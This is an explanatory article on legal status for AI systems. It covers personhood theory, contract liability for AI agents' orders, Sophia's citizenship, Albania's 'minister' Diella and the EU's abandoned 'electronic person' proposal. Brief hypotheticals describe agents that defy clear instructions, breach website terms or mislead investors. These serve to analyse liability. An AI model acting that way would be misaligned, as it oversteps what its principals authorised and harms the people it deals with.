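# Legal Status for AI Systems: Early Grants, Failed Proposals and Bans

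## What does it mean for an AI system to have legal status?

Legal status is any position that the law gives to an entity, from an entry in a register up to full legal personhood. A legal person is anyone or anything that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, such as a human being, a company or a state. So far, the law has treated computer programs and robots as things that persons own and use. Since 2017, several governments have changed this or announced that they would. Saudi Arabia declared a robot a citizen. The European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for advanced robots. A 2026 bill in Argentina would create a company that needs no employees and does business through AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions on their own over many steps, such as buying, contracting or sending payments. A number of US states have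 instead passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI.

These are quite different legal events, though news coverage tends to treat them as one story about robots getting rights. Telling them apart requires a little legal background.

### Natural and juridical persons

Human beings are natural persons. Every other legal person, such as a company, foundation, university or state, is a juridical person (also called an "artificial", "juristic" or "fictional" person). Legal philosopher Visa Kurki's *Legal Personhood* (2023) traces the idea to Roman cities, which could own property and make contracts in their own names. Medieval monks could not own property but their monasteries could, and Pope Innocent IV explained this by calling such bodies fictional persons, which could hold assets but could not be excommunicated. Modern legislatures also define "person" to include such bodies. In Acts of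 the US Congress, for example, the word covers corporations, companies and partnerships as well as individuals, unless the context indicates otherwise.

Companies did not have to be able to think to become legal persons, so many legal scholars hold that a legislature can make almost anything a legal person by passing a law. Kurki calls this the "Anything-Goes View" and does not share it. No legislature seems to have made software a legal person. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) report in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that AI systems are legal objects, not legal subjects, everywhere the law has ruled on the matter.

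The same three writers distinguish between the two families of person. The law *recognises* natural persons, who would exist without it, and *constitutes* fictional ones, which a legislature can create and abolish. Kurki is more sceptical of the claim about natural persons. Slave-owning societies withheld most of legal personhood from slaves, and for centuries English law folded much of a married woman's legal existence into her husband's, so being human has not always been enough for full legal personhood. The distinction suggests two routes to personhood for AI. A government might make an AI system a person for convenience, as it does with companies, so that there is someone to pay or to sue, or it might do so because it thinks the system is owed something for its own sake. Kurki notes that legal writing on AI mostly relies on arguments from convenience.

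### Personhood as a bundle

Most lawyers learn the view that anything that holds rights or duties, or can hold them, is a legal person, and everything else is a thing. Kurki thinks this view fits the facts badly. Animal welfare laws arguably give animals some rights, and slaves in the antebellum United States could appeal criminal convictions, yet jurists class neither as persons.

Kurki instead treats personhood as a bundle of separate capacities, much as lawyers treat ownership as a bundle of separate rights, such as the rights to use a piece of land, sell it and keep others off it. An entity can have some of these capacities and lack others. Some are passive, and even a newborn has them. Others are active and require an agent that can decide and answer for its decisions. The table applies a simplified version of Kurki's list.

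| Capacity | Adult human | Infant | Company | AI system today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own property | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Make contracts | Yes | Through a representative | Through those who act for it | Not for itself |
| Sue | Yes | Through a representative | Yes | No |
| Answer in court for debts and harm | Yes | No; a representative carries the duties | Yes | No |
| Undergo criminal punishment | Yes | No | Yes, chiefly fines | No |
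| Legal protection of life and body | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Kurki proposes three scales for AI in particular. The first measures how far the system has rights and duties separate from its owner's, the second whether it can make binding decisions that nobody else can cancel, and the third whether it or someone else is responsible for harm it causes. A legislature could move an AI system up one scale and leave it at the bottom of the others. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, proposes that lawmakers do this deliberately, by separating the rights and duties of personhood and giving particular AI systems only the obligations that solve a particular problem. A system could, for instance, be liable to sanctions without having a vote.

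Virginia's traffic code gives a delivery robot on a pavement "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian", and whether that makes the robot a legal person depends on the theory. The philosopher David Gunkel reads the phrase as a real grant of rights, which on the switch view would make the robot a person. Kurki answers that it may be shorthand for applying the pedestrian rules to the robot, and points out that the same code gives electric bicycles the rights of a bicycle. If a driver crushes the robot, the compensation presumably goes to its owner. The robot cannot own property, make contracts or sue, so it has almost nothing from the bundle, whatever the code's wording.

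In *Shaving Ockham* (2021), a review of Kurki's earlier book, Raffael Fasel objects that the bundle view is needlessly complicated and that a simpler test, whether the entity holds fundamental rights, sorts the familiar cases just as well. Companies pass because they have a right to property, and animals fail because their protections are thin. Fasel may be right about animals, the subject of the review. The delivery robot fails both tests, but the bundle view has a practical advantage for AI because it makes us ask exactly which capacity a new law confers.

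### Five things that headlines run together

An honorary title gives an AI system none of these capacities. If a city names a robot its ambassador, the robot's owner can still sell it.

Citizenship gives human beings a passport and usually a vote, but it builds on legal personhood that they already have. Kurki observes that whether citizenship alone would make a non-person a person depends on the country's law. If a government declares a robot a citizen or resident and changes nothing else, courts have to guess whether the robot can own a flat or refuse to be switched off. Saudi Arabia declared the robot Sophia a citizen, and Kurki concludes that, in the absence of evidence to the contrary, the grant was a marketing stunt.

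Entry in an official register is a more modest status than personhood, but it may do more. Ships, cars and, in many places, dogs have numbers in official registers, but registration does not make them legal persons. It gives them what Leibo and colleagues call an address, a stable way to find the thing and attach consequences to it. A car's entry normally leads to a human being or company responsible for it. A register of AI agents could work the same way without giving the agents any rights.

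Full personhood would mean that an AI system owned money, made contracts in its own name and owed its own debts. Most people imagine this when they hear that a robot has "rights", and it is the only one of the five items that no government has granted.

The last possibility is that an AI system controls a company. The company is an ordinary juridical person with the full set of commercial rights and duties, and the software decides what the company does. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that flexible US company law already allows software to have complete and irrevocable control. The software would still legally be a thing, though someone doing business with the company might struggle to tell it apart from a legal person.

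### What a company adds

Kurki gives the example of Mary, a vet who forms a one-person company, Mary Inc., to run her new practice. Mary is still one human being, but she now has two legal "masks" through which she can sign contracts and own things. The practice's equipment and debts belong to the company, while the house and mortgage belong to Mary herself.

The company's separate pool of assets matters most when the company cannot pay its debts. If Mary puts in 20,000 dollars and the practice fails owing 70,000, the creditors can take what the company has but not her house. This is because of limited liability, the rule that a company's owners do not pay its debts beyond what they put in. Delaware, where many US businesses choose to register, sets out the rule in the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*. The debts of a limited liability company (LLC), "whether arising in contract,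 tort or otherwise", are the company's alone, and nobody owes them merely for being a member (an owner) or a manager. The Act also lets a person become the sole member without contributing anything, so a Delaware LLC can exist, sign contracts and run up debts with nothing in its account.

Limited liability does not always protect members. They can personally guarantee the company's debts, as banks usually require of small businesses. Creditors can also sometimes enforce a member's promise to contribute capital. An unpaid lender tried this in the Delaware courts, suing both the company and a co-founder who had never contributed the promised money. Members are shielded only from liability that comes merely from being a member, so one who personally defrauds a supplier is liable for the fraud. In extreme cases, a court will "pierce the veil" and ignore the company's separateness. How readily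 courts should do this to LLCs is disputed, and the law firm MG+M's *The Delaware LLC Is Not a Corporation* argues that LLCs need a different test from corporations.

### An unpaid order for 50,000 dollars

Ana imports kitchen equipment in Delaware and uses an AI agent to restock. The agent orders $50,000 worth of coffee machines from a wholesaler, and no one on Ana's side sees the order before it is sent. The wholesaler ships the machines, but nobody pays the invoice when it is due.

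Ana cannot get out of the order by arguing that a machine placed it. The Delaware Code's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, in force since 2000, provides that the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program can also form a contract with a human being. The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* uses the same words. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Automated transaction contracts*, "the parties" form the contract through the interaction of their electronic agents. This wording shows most clearly that the software is the means by which two persons deal with each other.

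The wholesaler must then show who the other person is. This step is attribution, the legal rule that treats what a machine does as the act of a particular person or company. The software does not qualify as a person. Delaware's definition covers individuals, companies, trusts, estates, government agencies and "any other legal or commercial entity", and a program that the law treats as an object is hard to fit even into that last phrase. An electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", which the wholesaler may prove in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. Ana's login and delivery address would be strong evidence that the act was hers.

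If Ana trades in her own name, the wholesaler can sue her for breach of contract. Under the sales law that nearly all US states share, a seller can recover the agreed price of goods the buyer has accepted, so the wholesaler can claim the full 50,000 dollars and, if it wins, collect from Ana's savings. The wholesaler has no contract claim against the developer of the AI model, because the developer is not a party to the sale.

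Suppose the agent ordered 500 machines when Ana wanted 50. Delaware lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent if they had no chance to correct it, as when a shopper mistypes a quantity on a website. Ana's own software made this error, so Ana has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. An agent that defies clear instructions raises a harder question. Delaware defines an electronic agent as a program "used independently to initiate an action", which favours the wholesaler because it implies that someone is using the program. But the legislature adopted that definition with far simpler programs in mind.

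Now suppose that Ana runs the business through an LLC with $8,000 in the bank, and has already sold the machines and spent the proceeds on rent. The wholesaler's claim is just as strong, but it is against the company. The wholesaler wins a judgment for $50,000 and collects at most $8,000, unless Ana guaranteed the debt or did something that triggers an exception to limited liability. The shortfall would be the same if a human clerk had placed the order instead of the AI agent.

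Present law handles AI systems worst when no person is responsible for the software. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner dies. The wholesaler cannot sue the agent. It could try suing the owner's estate, which is a "person" in Delaware, but would have trouble showing that an order placed years after the owner's death was the owner's act. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court might seize the agent's operating funds, as a court under maritime law can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or out of reach.

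They describe the ship as "personified". Alexander and colleagues deny that suing a ship or a cargo makes it a person. In their view, the procedure only gives the court power over property whose owners are absent or unknown. If Alexander and colleagues are right, a legislature could help the wholesaler by letting courts seize an ownerless agent's money without making the agent a person.

### Why it has become a practical question

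Wholesalers rarely had to think about these questions when software could only reorder stock at a preset level. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes agents that already make household purchases and travel arrangements. It also describes a founder who assigns market research, a product prototype and an investor pitch to a team of agents that work without human oversight. One agent may breach a website's terms of use, another may copy a patented design, and the pitch may mislead investors. A human employee who did these things could be personally liable, but the agents cannot be. Kolt regards holding the founder liable for what autonomous agents do as a separate challenge. As agents work alone for longer and handle more money, people will more often have an unpaid invoice and need to find a person to sue.

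Governments can give AI a new kind of legal status or rule out legal personhood for it. A first mover is the first government to put a new kind of legal status for AI into its law. An announcement or a bill does not make a government a first mover, although either may influence other governments before any law is in force. A personhood ban is a law under which AI is not, or may not become, a legal person. A ban that did only this would not change the wholesaler's claims against Ana and her company, since the wholesaler could not sue the software anyway.

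## Did any robot gain rights from citizenship or official titles?

No robot or AI system appears to have gained an enforceable right from a grant of citizenship, residence or office. Several governments have made such grants, which can look much like changes in the law when they are announced. Readers can check whether a grant changed the law by asking what legal instrument the government used, what right or duty it created, who could enforce that right or duty, and what happened afterwards.

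A grant can be official without having legal effect. An honorary doctorate in medicine and a medical licence may both be sealed official documents, but only the licence lets its holder prescribe drugs. A grant is legal, and not merely ceremonial, if it lets somebody get something from a court or public office that they could not get before. Even then, the one who gains may not be the robot. This is roughly what happened in Albania, where a presidential decree named a machine but changed only a human being's legal position.

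### Sophia

Sophia is a humanoid robot that the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics built in 2015. In October 2017 it appeared on stage at the Future Investment Initiative, a conference for international investors in Riyadh. DW's *Saudi Arabia grants robot citizenship* (2017) reports that the moderator, journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin, told the robot during an interview that it had just received the first Saudi citizenship for a robot. The Ministry of Culture and Information confirmed this in a statement. DW asked the ministry what benefits the robot would receive and got no reply.

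Contemporary reports mention no other official act, such as issuing an identity number or making an entry in a civil register. Saudi Arabia's 1954 nationality law covers descent, marriage and naturalisation after long residence, and a machine from Hong Kong does not seem to fit any of these routes. The king can also grant citizenship by royal order, but the reports mention no such order for Sophia.

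Many journalists took the announcement at face value. Korosec (2017), in *Saudi Arabia's Newest Citizen Is a Robot*, wrote that the kingdom was the first country to give a bot "the same status reserved for humans". That status would have had practical consequences. Saudi citizens receive a share of the country's oil revenues, for instance, so an official would have had to decide whether to pay Sophia and into whose account. Robohub's *Three concerns about granting citizenship to robot Sophia* (2017), by Hussein Abbass, a professor who works on trustworthy autonomous systems, gives other consequences as reasons why the grant was premature. If Sophia could vote, it would be unclear whether the robot or its manufacturer was choosing the candidate. If it had a legal identity separate from its maker's, it would presumably owe income tax. A police officer who saw Sophia and a woman under attack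 at the same moment might have to choose which of them to protect. There is no report of a Saudi official having to deal with any of these issues, which suggests that there may have been no grant at all.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objected that legal standing for robots would help companies, which could shift liability and tax onto the machines they make. This is a serious worry about real personhood, such as the European Parliament's proposed "electronic person" status, but it applies less to Sophia's citizenship, because nobody can shift a debt onto a robot that has no way to own money. If Sophia had injured someone in the conference hall, the victim would still have had to seek compensation from Hanson Robotics or the organisers.

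People were angriest about how Sophia's treatment compared with that of human beings in the kingdom. Saudi women at the time needed a male guardian and had to wear a hijab, and Saudis on social media soon pointed out that Sophia had neither. DW noted that the kingdom rarely naturalises foreigners and withholds citizenship from its badly treated migrant labourers. Hadeel Shaikh, a Saudi woman whose four-year-old daughter had a Lebanese father and therefore no Saudi citizenship, told Reuters that the news "hit a sore spot", a remark that The World's *Saudi Arabia has a new citizen* reprinted. An analysis in the South China Morning Post's *Saudi Arabia grants citizenship to Hong Kong robot Sophia* described a simulated woman with freedoms that real Saudi women lacked.

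The criticism of Saudi Arabia's priorities was hard to answer, but it was mistaken about Sophia's legal position. Hanson Robotics decided what Sophia wore and where it went, so the robot was not free to go bareheaded. The company kept exhibiting it after the conference much as before.

Kristian Coates Ulrichsen, a Middle East specialist at Rice University, told The World that the grant was "more of a public relations exercise" aimed at technology investors the crown prince was courting. The prince wanted foreign money to make the economy less dependent on oil, and in particular to build Neom, a $500 billion city planned to have more robots than people.

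### Residents and relatives in local registers

In November 2017 the Tokyo ward of Shibuya made a chatbot named Shibuya Mirai a resident, giving it a special residence certificate that was a novelty version of the ordinary document. The chatbot had the character of a seven-year-old boy, and people could message it through the LINE app. Under Japan's Local Autonomy Act, residents of a municipality may use its services on equal terms and must share in their cost. Shibuya Mirai had no need for services such as nurseries and no income to tax. Its purpose was to chat with residents and pass their opinions on to the ward.

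Japanese local governments had been giving out certificates of this kind for years. In 2003 the city of Niiza gave one to the cartoon robot Astro Boy, and a ward of Yokohama gave one to Tama-chan, a wild seal that frequented local rivers. Nobody thought the seal had acquired any rights, but foreign residents, whom the law then excluded from the real resident register, protested in Yokohama with whiskers painted on their faces. Their complaint was much like the one Saudi women made about Sophia.

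In Japan, a family register matters more than a residence certificate because people use it to prove their nationality and parentage. According to the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, the city of Nanto gave one in 2010 to Paro, a robot seal used in therapy, and listed its inventor, Takanori Shibata, as its father. A valid entry would have made Paro one of Shibata's heirs, but there is no sign that anyone has treated it as one. Belgian press reports from early 2017 describe a birth registration for a humanoid Pepper robot in the city of Hasselt, but they are weak evidence of what, if anything, a registrar entered in the official records.

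### Diella

Albania's case is different because the head of state signed a decree, which a constitutional court later had to interpret. Diella began as a digital assistant on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. In September 2025, after winning a fourth term, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of the new cabinet who "has been created virtually" (CP24, *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption*, 2025). Diella was to oversee public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services, where Albania has long had a problem with corruption.

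On 12 September President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama by decree no. 331. Article 2 made the prime minister responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of a Ministry of Artificial Intelligence called Diella. Three days later Begaj appointed the cabinet by decree no. 333. Diella was not among the 16 ministers, as Euronews Albania noted in *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. The Albanian Government's list of those who took the oath mentions Diella only in Rama's entry, among the prime minister's responsibilities. The Presidency had already told reporters that Article 2 assigned the prime minister "a specific function", according to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the 'Virtual Minister' Be Carried Out?*, so the duty created by the decree was Rama's.

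Rama gave the new minister, Diella, part of his speaking time in parliament and explained that the decree had placed Diella among the prime minister's responsibilities, as Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reported. The avatar's recorded speech included a complaint about being called unconstitutional. Parliament then approved the cabinet within minutes and without debate, amid opposition uproar, according to Tirana Times' *Albania's Fourth Rama Government Approved Without Debate* (2025).

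Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul Article 2 and the matching sentence in decree no. 333. They argued that the president had invented a new ministerial structure, given Rama a responsibility with no basis in the Constitution or the law, and bypassed the safeguards for appointing ministers. According to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI*, the party also warned against giving public tasks to a mechanism that cannot take responsibility for its choices.

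A majority of the court rejected the petition on 8 October 2026. The judges remarked that the question was new to them. They held that the use of AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, in a decision that Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) printed in full. Yet they did not annul anything, because they found no route by which they could review the decrees:

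- The court can review general rules, but the clause on Diella affected only the prime minister and laid down no general rule.
- It can settle disputes over powers between state bodies, but the deputies were not a party to such a dispute.
- It can check the eligibility and appointment of people who hold constitutional office, but Diella did not hold one, whatever the decrees called it.

The full reasons followed on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the majority described Diella as an AI program with no legal capacity or rights of its own, so the rules on who may become a minister did not apply to it. They also decided that Diella was not a ministry, which is a juridical person, because it had no organisational structure, separate assets or legal responsibility of its own. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari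 and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional.

The government won the case on the ground that Diella was not a minister. The decrees remain in force, but the court's reasons include most of what the opposition had said about Diella's lack of standing. Since the majority found that it could not review the clause, it did not decide whether Albania could give an AI system a real office by changing its legislation or its Constitution.

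Legal disputes over Diella have targeted the people and institutions behind it. In February 2026 the actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, went to the Administrative Court in Tirana. Her claim is against the Council of Ministers and other bodies, not Diella, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). Bisha says the original agreement covered only the assistant on e-Albania, which the government disputes. In a separate case, anti-corruption prosecutors obtained house arrest for the head and deputy head of the National Agency for Information Society, which built Diella, on suspicion of steering tenders to favoured companies. The allegations concern the officials' conduct, not any decision by Diella. The agency was still under investigation in September, a year after Diella became minister, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo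 de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

The title stayed in use after the court published its reasons. Eight days later, on 17 November 2026, the public broadcaster's headline had "Minister Diella" presenting a new system of centralised procurement (Kalemi, 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). At the launch, Rama stressed that technology would support every step of the process while humans made the decisions, according to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, from the government's Media and Information Agency. That role is much more modest than a cabinet post. Rama also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, according to 24 Ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026).

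### Publicity and precedent

All of these grants attracted attention, and some were probably worth the trouble for that alone. Sophia's citizenship got a Saudi investment conference covered by newspapers that would otherwise have ignored it. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), Rama was still promoting Diella at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable.

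These citizenships and titles also started arguments about robot rights. Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, told The World in 2017 that robots were "much dumber than insects" and too primitive to make use of rights. AI agents can now buy goods and negotiate, so that argument is much weaker today. She also suggested, in an argument that has held up better, that the law might one day protect lifelike robots for people's sake, if cruelty to the machines made people more callous. Such a law would create duties for people without giving robots rights they could enforce.

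The claim that these acts set a precedent is weaker. In law, a precedent is an earlier decision that a court follows, and more loosely it is an example that other governments copy. No court or legislature appears to have relied on Sophia's citizenship, Shibuya Mirai's residence or Diella's title as a reason to give an AI system rights. The European Parliament voted on electronic persons eight months before Sophia became a citizen, so her citizenship could not have influenced that vote. Other governments may well copy the publicity, since it is cheap and carries little legal risk. Only Diella's title led to a judgment, and that judgment supports the view that an AI system has no legal capacity.

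## What happened to the European Parliament's proposal for electronic persons?

The EU has never created electronic persons. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study the idea as one of several ways to compensate people harmed by robots. The Commission did not take it up, an expert group it had appointed rejected it in 2019, and Parliament agreed with the experts in 2020. Unlike Sophia's citizenship, the proposal was a serious attempt to settle who should pay when a machine that learns causes harm that nobody could have foreseen. EU lawmakers have since dealt with part of that problem in other ways, chiefly through a new law on defective products that applies from 9 December 2026.

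### The draft and the vote

Mady Delvaux, a Social Democrat from Luxembourg, drafted the proposal for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. Her draft, which Parliament published in 2016, went further than the text it eventually adopted. It described electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", including an obligation to pay for damage. Another option in the draft was a fund that could receive payments for robots' services and invest money in a robot's interest. Victims of property damage might have been able to claim only what the fund held. Delvaux also thought that the more autonomous a robot was, the less responsible other parties should be for what it did.

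News media reported that the EU might turn robots into persons with rights, but the Oxford Martin School's *Law-abiding robots?* (2016) pointed out that this was a draft report and any decision was years away. The legal affairs committee then removed the most striking parts and approved the report in January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. In the committee's version, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, electronic persons are a matter for "the long run" and have no rights, only the duty to pay for damage. The committee also cut the references to robots' earnings and the idea that a robot's autonomy should reduce other people's responsibility.

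The full Parliament debated the report on 15 February. According to the European Parliament's record (2017), Michał Boni, speaking for the civil liberties committee, thought it was too early for strong regulation and preferred a code of conduct. *Civil law rules on robotics*, in The Parliament Magazine, reported that the Commission's representative replied that EU law on machinery and product safety already applied to robots.

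The next day, Members adopted the resolution by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to the minutes in the EU's Official Journal, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017). The Parliament's press release and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* give the same figures. An official summary, the Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, instead gives 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, and Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work, repeats those figures. The summary's figures seem to have been copied from the wrong line of the table. The 451 votes were on a much smaller question, whether one of the introductory statements should mention strict liability, which means liability without proof of negligence.

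According to the same minutes, an amendment to delete the electronic-person clause failed by 313 votes to 285, with 20 abstentions. It would have passed if 15 of its opponents had switched sides. Parltrack's breakdown shows members of left-wing and right-wing parties on both sides. German Greens, Polish national conservatives and the French far right voted to delete the clause, German Social Democrats and British Labour members mostly voted to keep it, and Germany's Christian Democrats split 16 to 12.

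Delvaux was unhappy with the result even though the clause survived. Members had voted down a call for debate on a general basic income, and she blamed a "coalition of the right" for refusing an open discussion, Agence Europe reported. Members also removed a request for a system that would let consumers claim compensation together when intelligent machines malfunction. Such collective claims would probably have helped injured people sooner than electronic personality.

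### What Parliament asked the Commission to do

The electronic-person clause is paragraph 59(f) of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Paragraph 59 asks the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" the implications of all possible legal solutions when it assesses the impact of a future law. It gives six examples. The first five are about money:

- compulsory insurance for some kinds of robot, as for cars
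- a compensation fund that would, among other things, cover damage without insurance
- limited liability for makers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a fund or jointly take out insurance
- a choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot
- a registration number that would let anyone dealing with a robot look up its fund

The last example is "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run", under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply when robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with other people. Parliament therefore asked the Commission to study a possible future status, not to introduce it.

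Other parts of the resolution support the same conclusion. In paragraph 56 Parliament declared that "at least at the present stage" a human and not a robot must bear responsibility. Members voted separately on those six words and kept them, which left room for a different answer later. An annex sets out what Parliament wanted in the new law, including compulsory insurance and a fund to supplement it, but does not mention electronic persons.

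The proposed status was also meant only for robots with some sort of body, since Parliament's description of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support". The AI agent that ordered Ana's coffee machines exists only as software, so it would probably not have qualified.

None of this bound the Commission. Parliament cannot propose most EU laws, but a treaty provision, Article 225, lets it ask the Commission to do so. The Commission may refuse if it gives its reasons, according to the press release. Creating electronic persons would have required a Commission proposal and then the agreement of Parliament and the national governments, but the Commission never made such a proposal.

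Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017) criticized most news coverage for leading with "personhood" when the document had other merits, especially its code of ethical conduct for roboticists. That is a fair criticism of the headlines, but Parliament itself chose the term "electronic persons", which provoked most of the opposition that followed.

### A harm that nobody could foresee

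Suppose Marta buys a care robot that brings her father tea. Over several months it learns that he is happier when the tea arrives quickly, so it begins to move faster with fuller cups. One afternoon it collides with a visitor, Jonas, and scalds him badly. The manufacturer had tested the robot with reasonable care, and Marta had followed the instructions.

Under the law in 2017, Jonas would have had two main ways to seek compensation. He could sue for negligence, but neither Marta nor the manufacturer seems to have been negligent. Or he could use the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took care. He would have to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The manufacturer could then avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the robot on the market, or that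 nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time. Both defences fit fairly well if the robot went wrong because of what it learned in Marta's house.

Parliament was worried about this sort of case. It reasoned that the existing rules work when someone can trace the harm to a particular person who could have foreseen and avoided it, but that victims will sometimes be unable to do this because robots that learn from their own experience will behave unpredictably. If the robot were an electronic person, Jonas could sue it and collect from a fund or an insurance policy without having to work out whether the manufacturer, the programmer, Marta or her father was to blame.

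This argument does not show that the robot needs to be a person. A fund could pay Jonas either way, and without a fund or insurance the robot would have nothing to pay with. Parliament also overstated its premise that traditional rules would not suffice when a robot takes autonomous decisions. It had already acknowledged that manufacturers, owners and users could be strictly liable for what a robot does, and strict liability does not depend on whether they could have foreseen the harm. If a country made owners strictly liable for their robots, as many countries do for dogs, Jonas could recover from Marta and her insurer.

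Electronic personality might still have had some advantages over strict liability. A single defendant is convenient when a dozen companies have supplied parts, software and training data. Parliament also mentioned contracts, since some machines can now choose whom to deal with, negotiate terms and conclude agreements. A machine with legal personality could be bound by those agreements in its own name. This concern is mentioned in one paragraph of the resolution's reasoning and is not developed.

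### The case against

Some of the opposition came from a legal study of Delvaux's draft that the European Parliament itself published. In it, the French law professor Nathalie Nevejans advised Parliament to drop the idea of legal personality for robots. She also warned that the choice of liability rules could decide whether the new market "booms or busts".

In May 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body representing employers, workers and other groups, opposed any form of legal status for robots or AI. Its main objection, set out in an opinion on AI drafted by Catelijne Muller, was moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when somebody else bears the cost. Manufacturers would have less reason to make their robots safe if the robots were liable instead. The Committee also rejected the comparison with limited companies, arguing that a human being is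 always ultimately responsible for a company.

This last point is only partly right. A director is personally liable for fraud, but limited liability kept Ana's wholesaler from collecting the company's debt from Ana. The moral hazard objection is much stronger, though it depends on how the scheme works. If manufacturers had to pay higher premiums for dangerous robots, they would still have a reason to make them safe.

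In April 2018, 156 experts from 14 European countries, including computer scientists, lawyers and company heads, sent the Commission an open letter against electronic personality. Nevejans was one of the people behind it. The signatories thought Parliament had overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do, and they disagreed that victims could never prove who was liable. They also considered the legal models that a robot's status might follow and rejected each one.

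They argued that the status could not follow the model of a human being, because the robot would then hold human rights, such as the rights to dignity and pay, which would conflict with the rights of human beings. That objection seems right, but hardly anyone had proposed that model. The clause Parliament adopted gave robots a duty to pay for damage and no rights. A legislature could also create a legal status without a right to dignity, as it does for companies.

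They also argued that the status could not follow the model of a company or other juridical person, because human beings always represent and direct such a person, and nobody does this for a robot. Nearly all existing companies fit this description, and even a foundation, which has no owners, has a board. But this does not show that the model is unusable. When New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, it solved the same problem by appointing two people to speak for the river. A law could likewise require every electronic person to have a human representative. The better question would then be why Jonas should sue the robot instead of somebody with the money to compensate him.

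The letter's remaining model was the trust, in which one person, the trustee, holds property for the benefit of another. The signatories objected that trusts are complicated, that they would not solve the problem of liability, and that a human trustee would still have to manage things in the last resort. Here I think the objection counts in favour of a trust

 for somebody in Jonas's position, who would be glad to find a human being in charge of the money. In English law a trust is not a legal person anyway, and people sue the trustee. A trustee who held a robot's compensation fund would be doing much the same job as the fund that Parliament had in mind, with no need for an electronic person.

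The signatories left out an older model that fits the proposal more closely. A Roman slave was not a legal person but could trade with a *peculium*, a sum the master had set aside, and the master's liability for the slave's business debts was often limited to that sum. Ugo Pagallo had discussed a digital version for robots in *The Laws of Robots* (2013). Because the Roman fund could limit liability without making the slave a legal person, this example weakens the case for electronic persons more than the letter's survey of models does.

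### How the EU settled on human defendants

The Commission's AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, published later in April 2018, contained no plan for electronic persons. The Commission asked a group of legal experts whether existing liability rules on products and negligence still worked.

In November 2019, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies concluded in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes. The harm they cause can generally be traced to risks that existing persons have created, and where it cannot, the experts preferred new laws aimed at existing persons.

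The experts tested the idea on a driverless car. If the car itself were liable, somebody would have to insure it or give it assets before victims could be compensated, and the law would have to decide who. If the assets were too small, victims would try to seek compensation from whoever benefited from the car, which the experts called "piercing the electronic veil". If the assets were large enough to match existing compensation, making the car a person would be a formality. This is the most convincing argument against paragraph 59(f), because it holds however capable the machine becomes. But the experts confined it to liability and took no position on company law, such as whether an AI system could sit on a board.

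The experts' alternative directly addressed the 2017 worry about unforeseeable harm. Operators of technology that could cause significant harm in public spaces would be strictly liable. Manufacturers would be strictly liable for defects that appeared after sale if they still controlled the updates, and could not argue in their defence that science had been unable to reveal the defect. Jonas would have a good claim against the robot's manufacturer. The experts also recommended compulsory insurance for some risks, and compensation funds for victims when the wrongdoer was uninsured or unknown.

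Parliament changed its mind on 20 October 2020, when it adopted a resolution on civil liability for AI by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Members, with the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss as rapporteur, now thought it unnecessary to give AI systems legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. They proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury and up to €1 million for other significant damage.

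Under that proposal, an operator of any other AI system would have had to prove that it had taken proper care, and could not have avoided liability by blaming the system's autonomy. Marta could not have used that excuse, the easiest one, against Jonas. But if her robot did not count as high-risk and she could show that she had chosen and supervised it carefully, he would still have recovered nothing from her.

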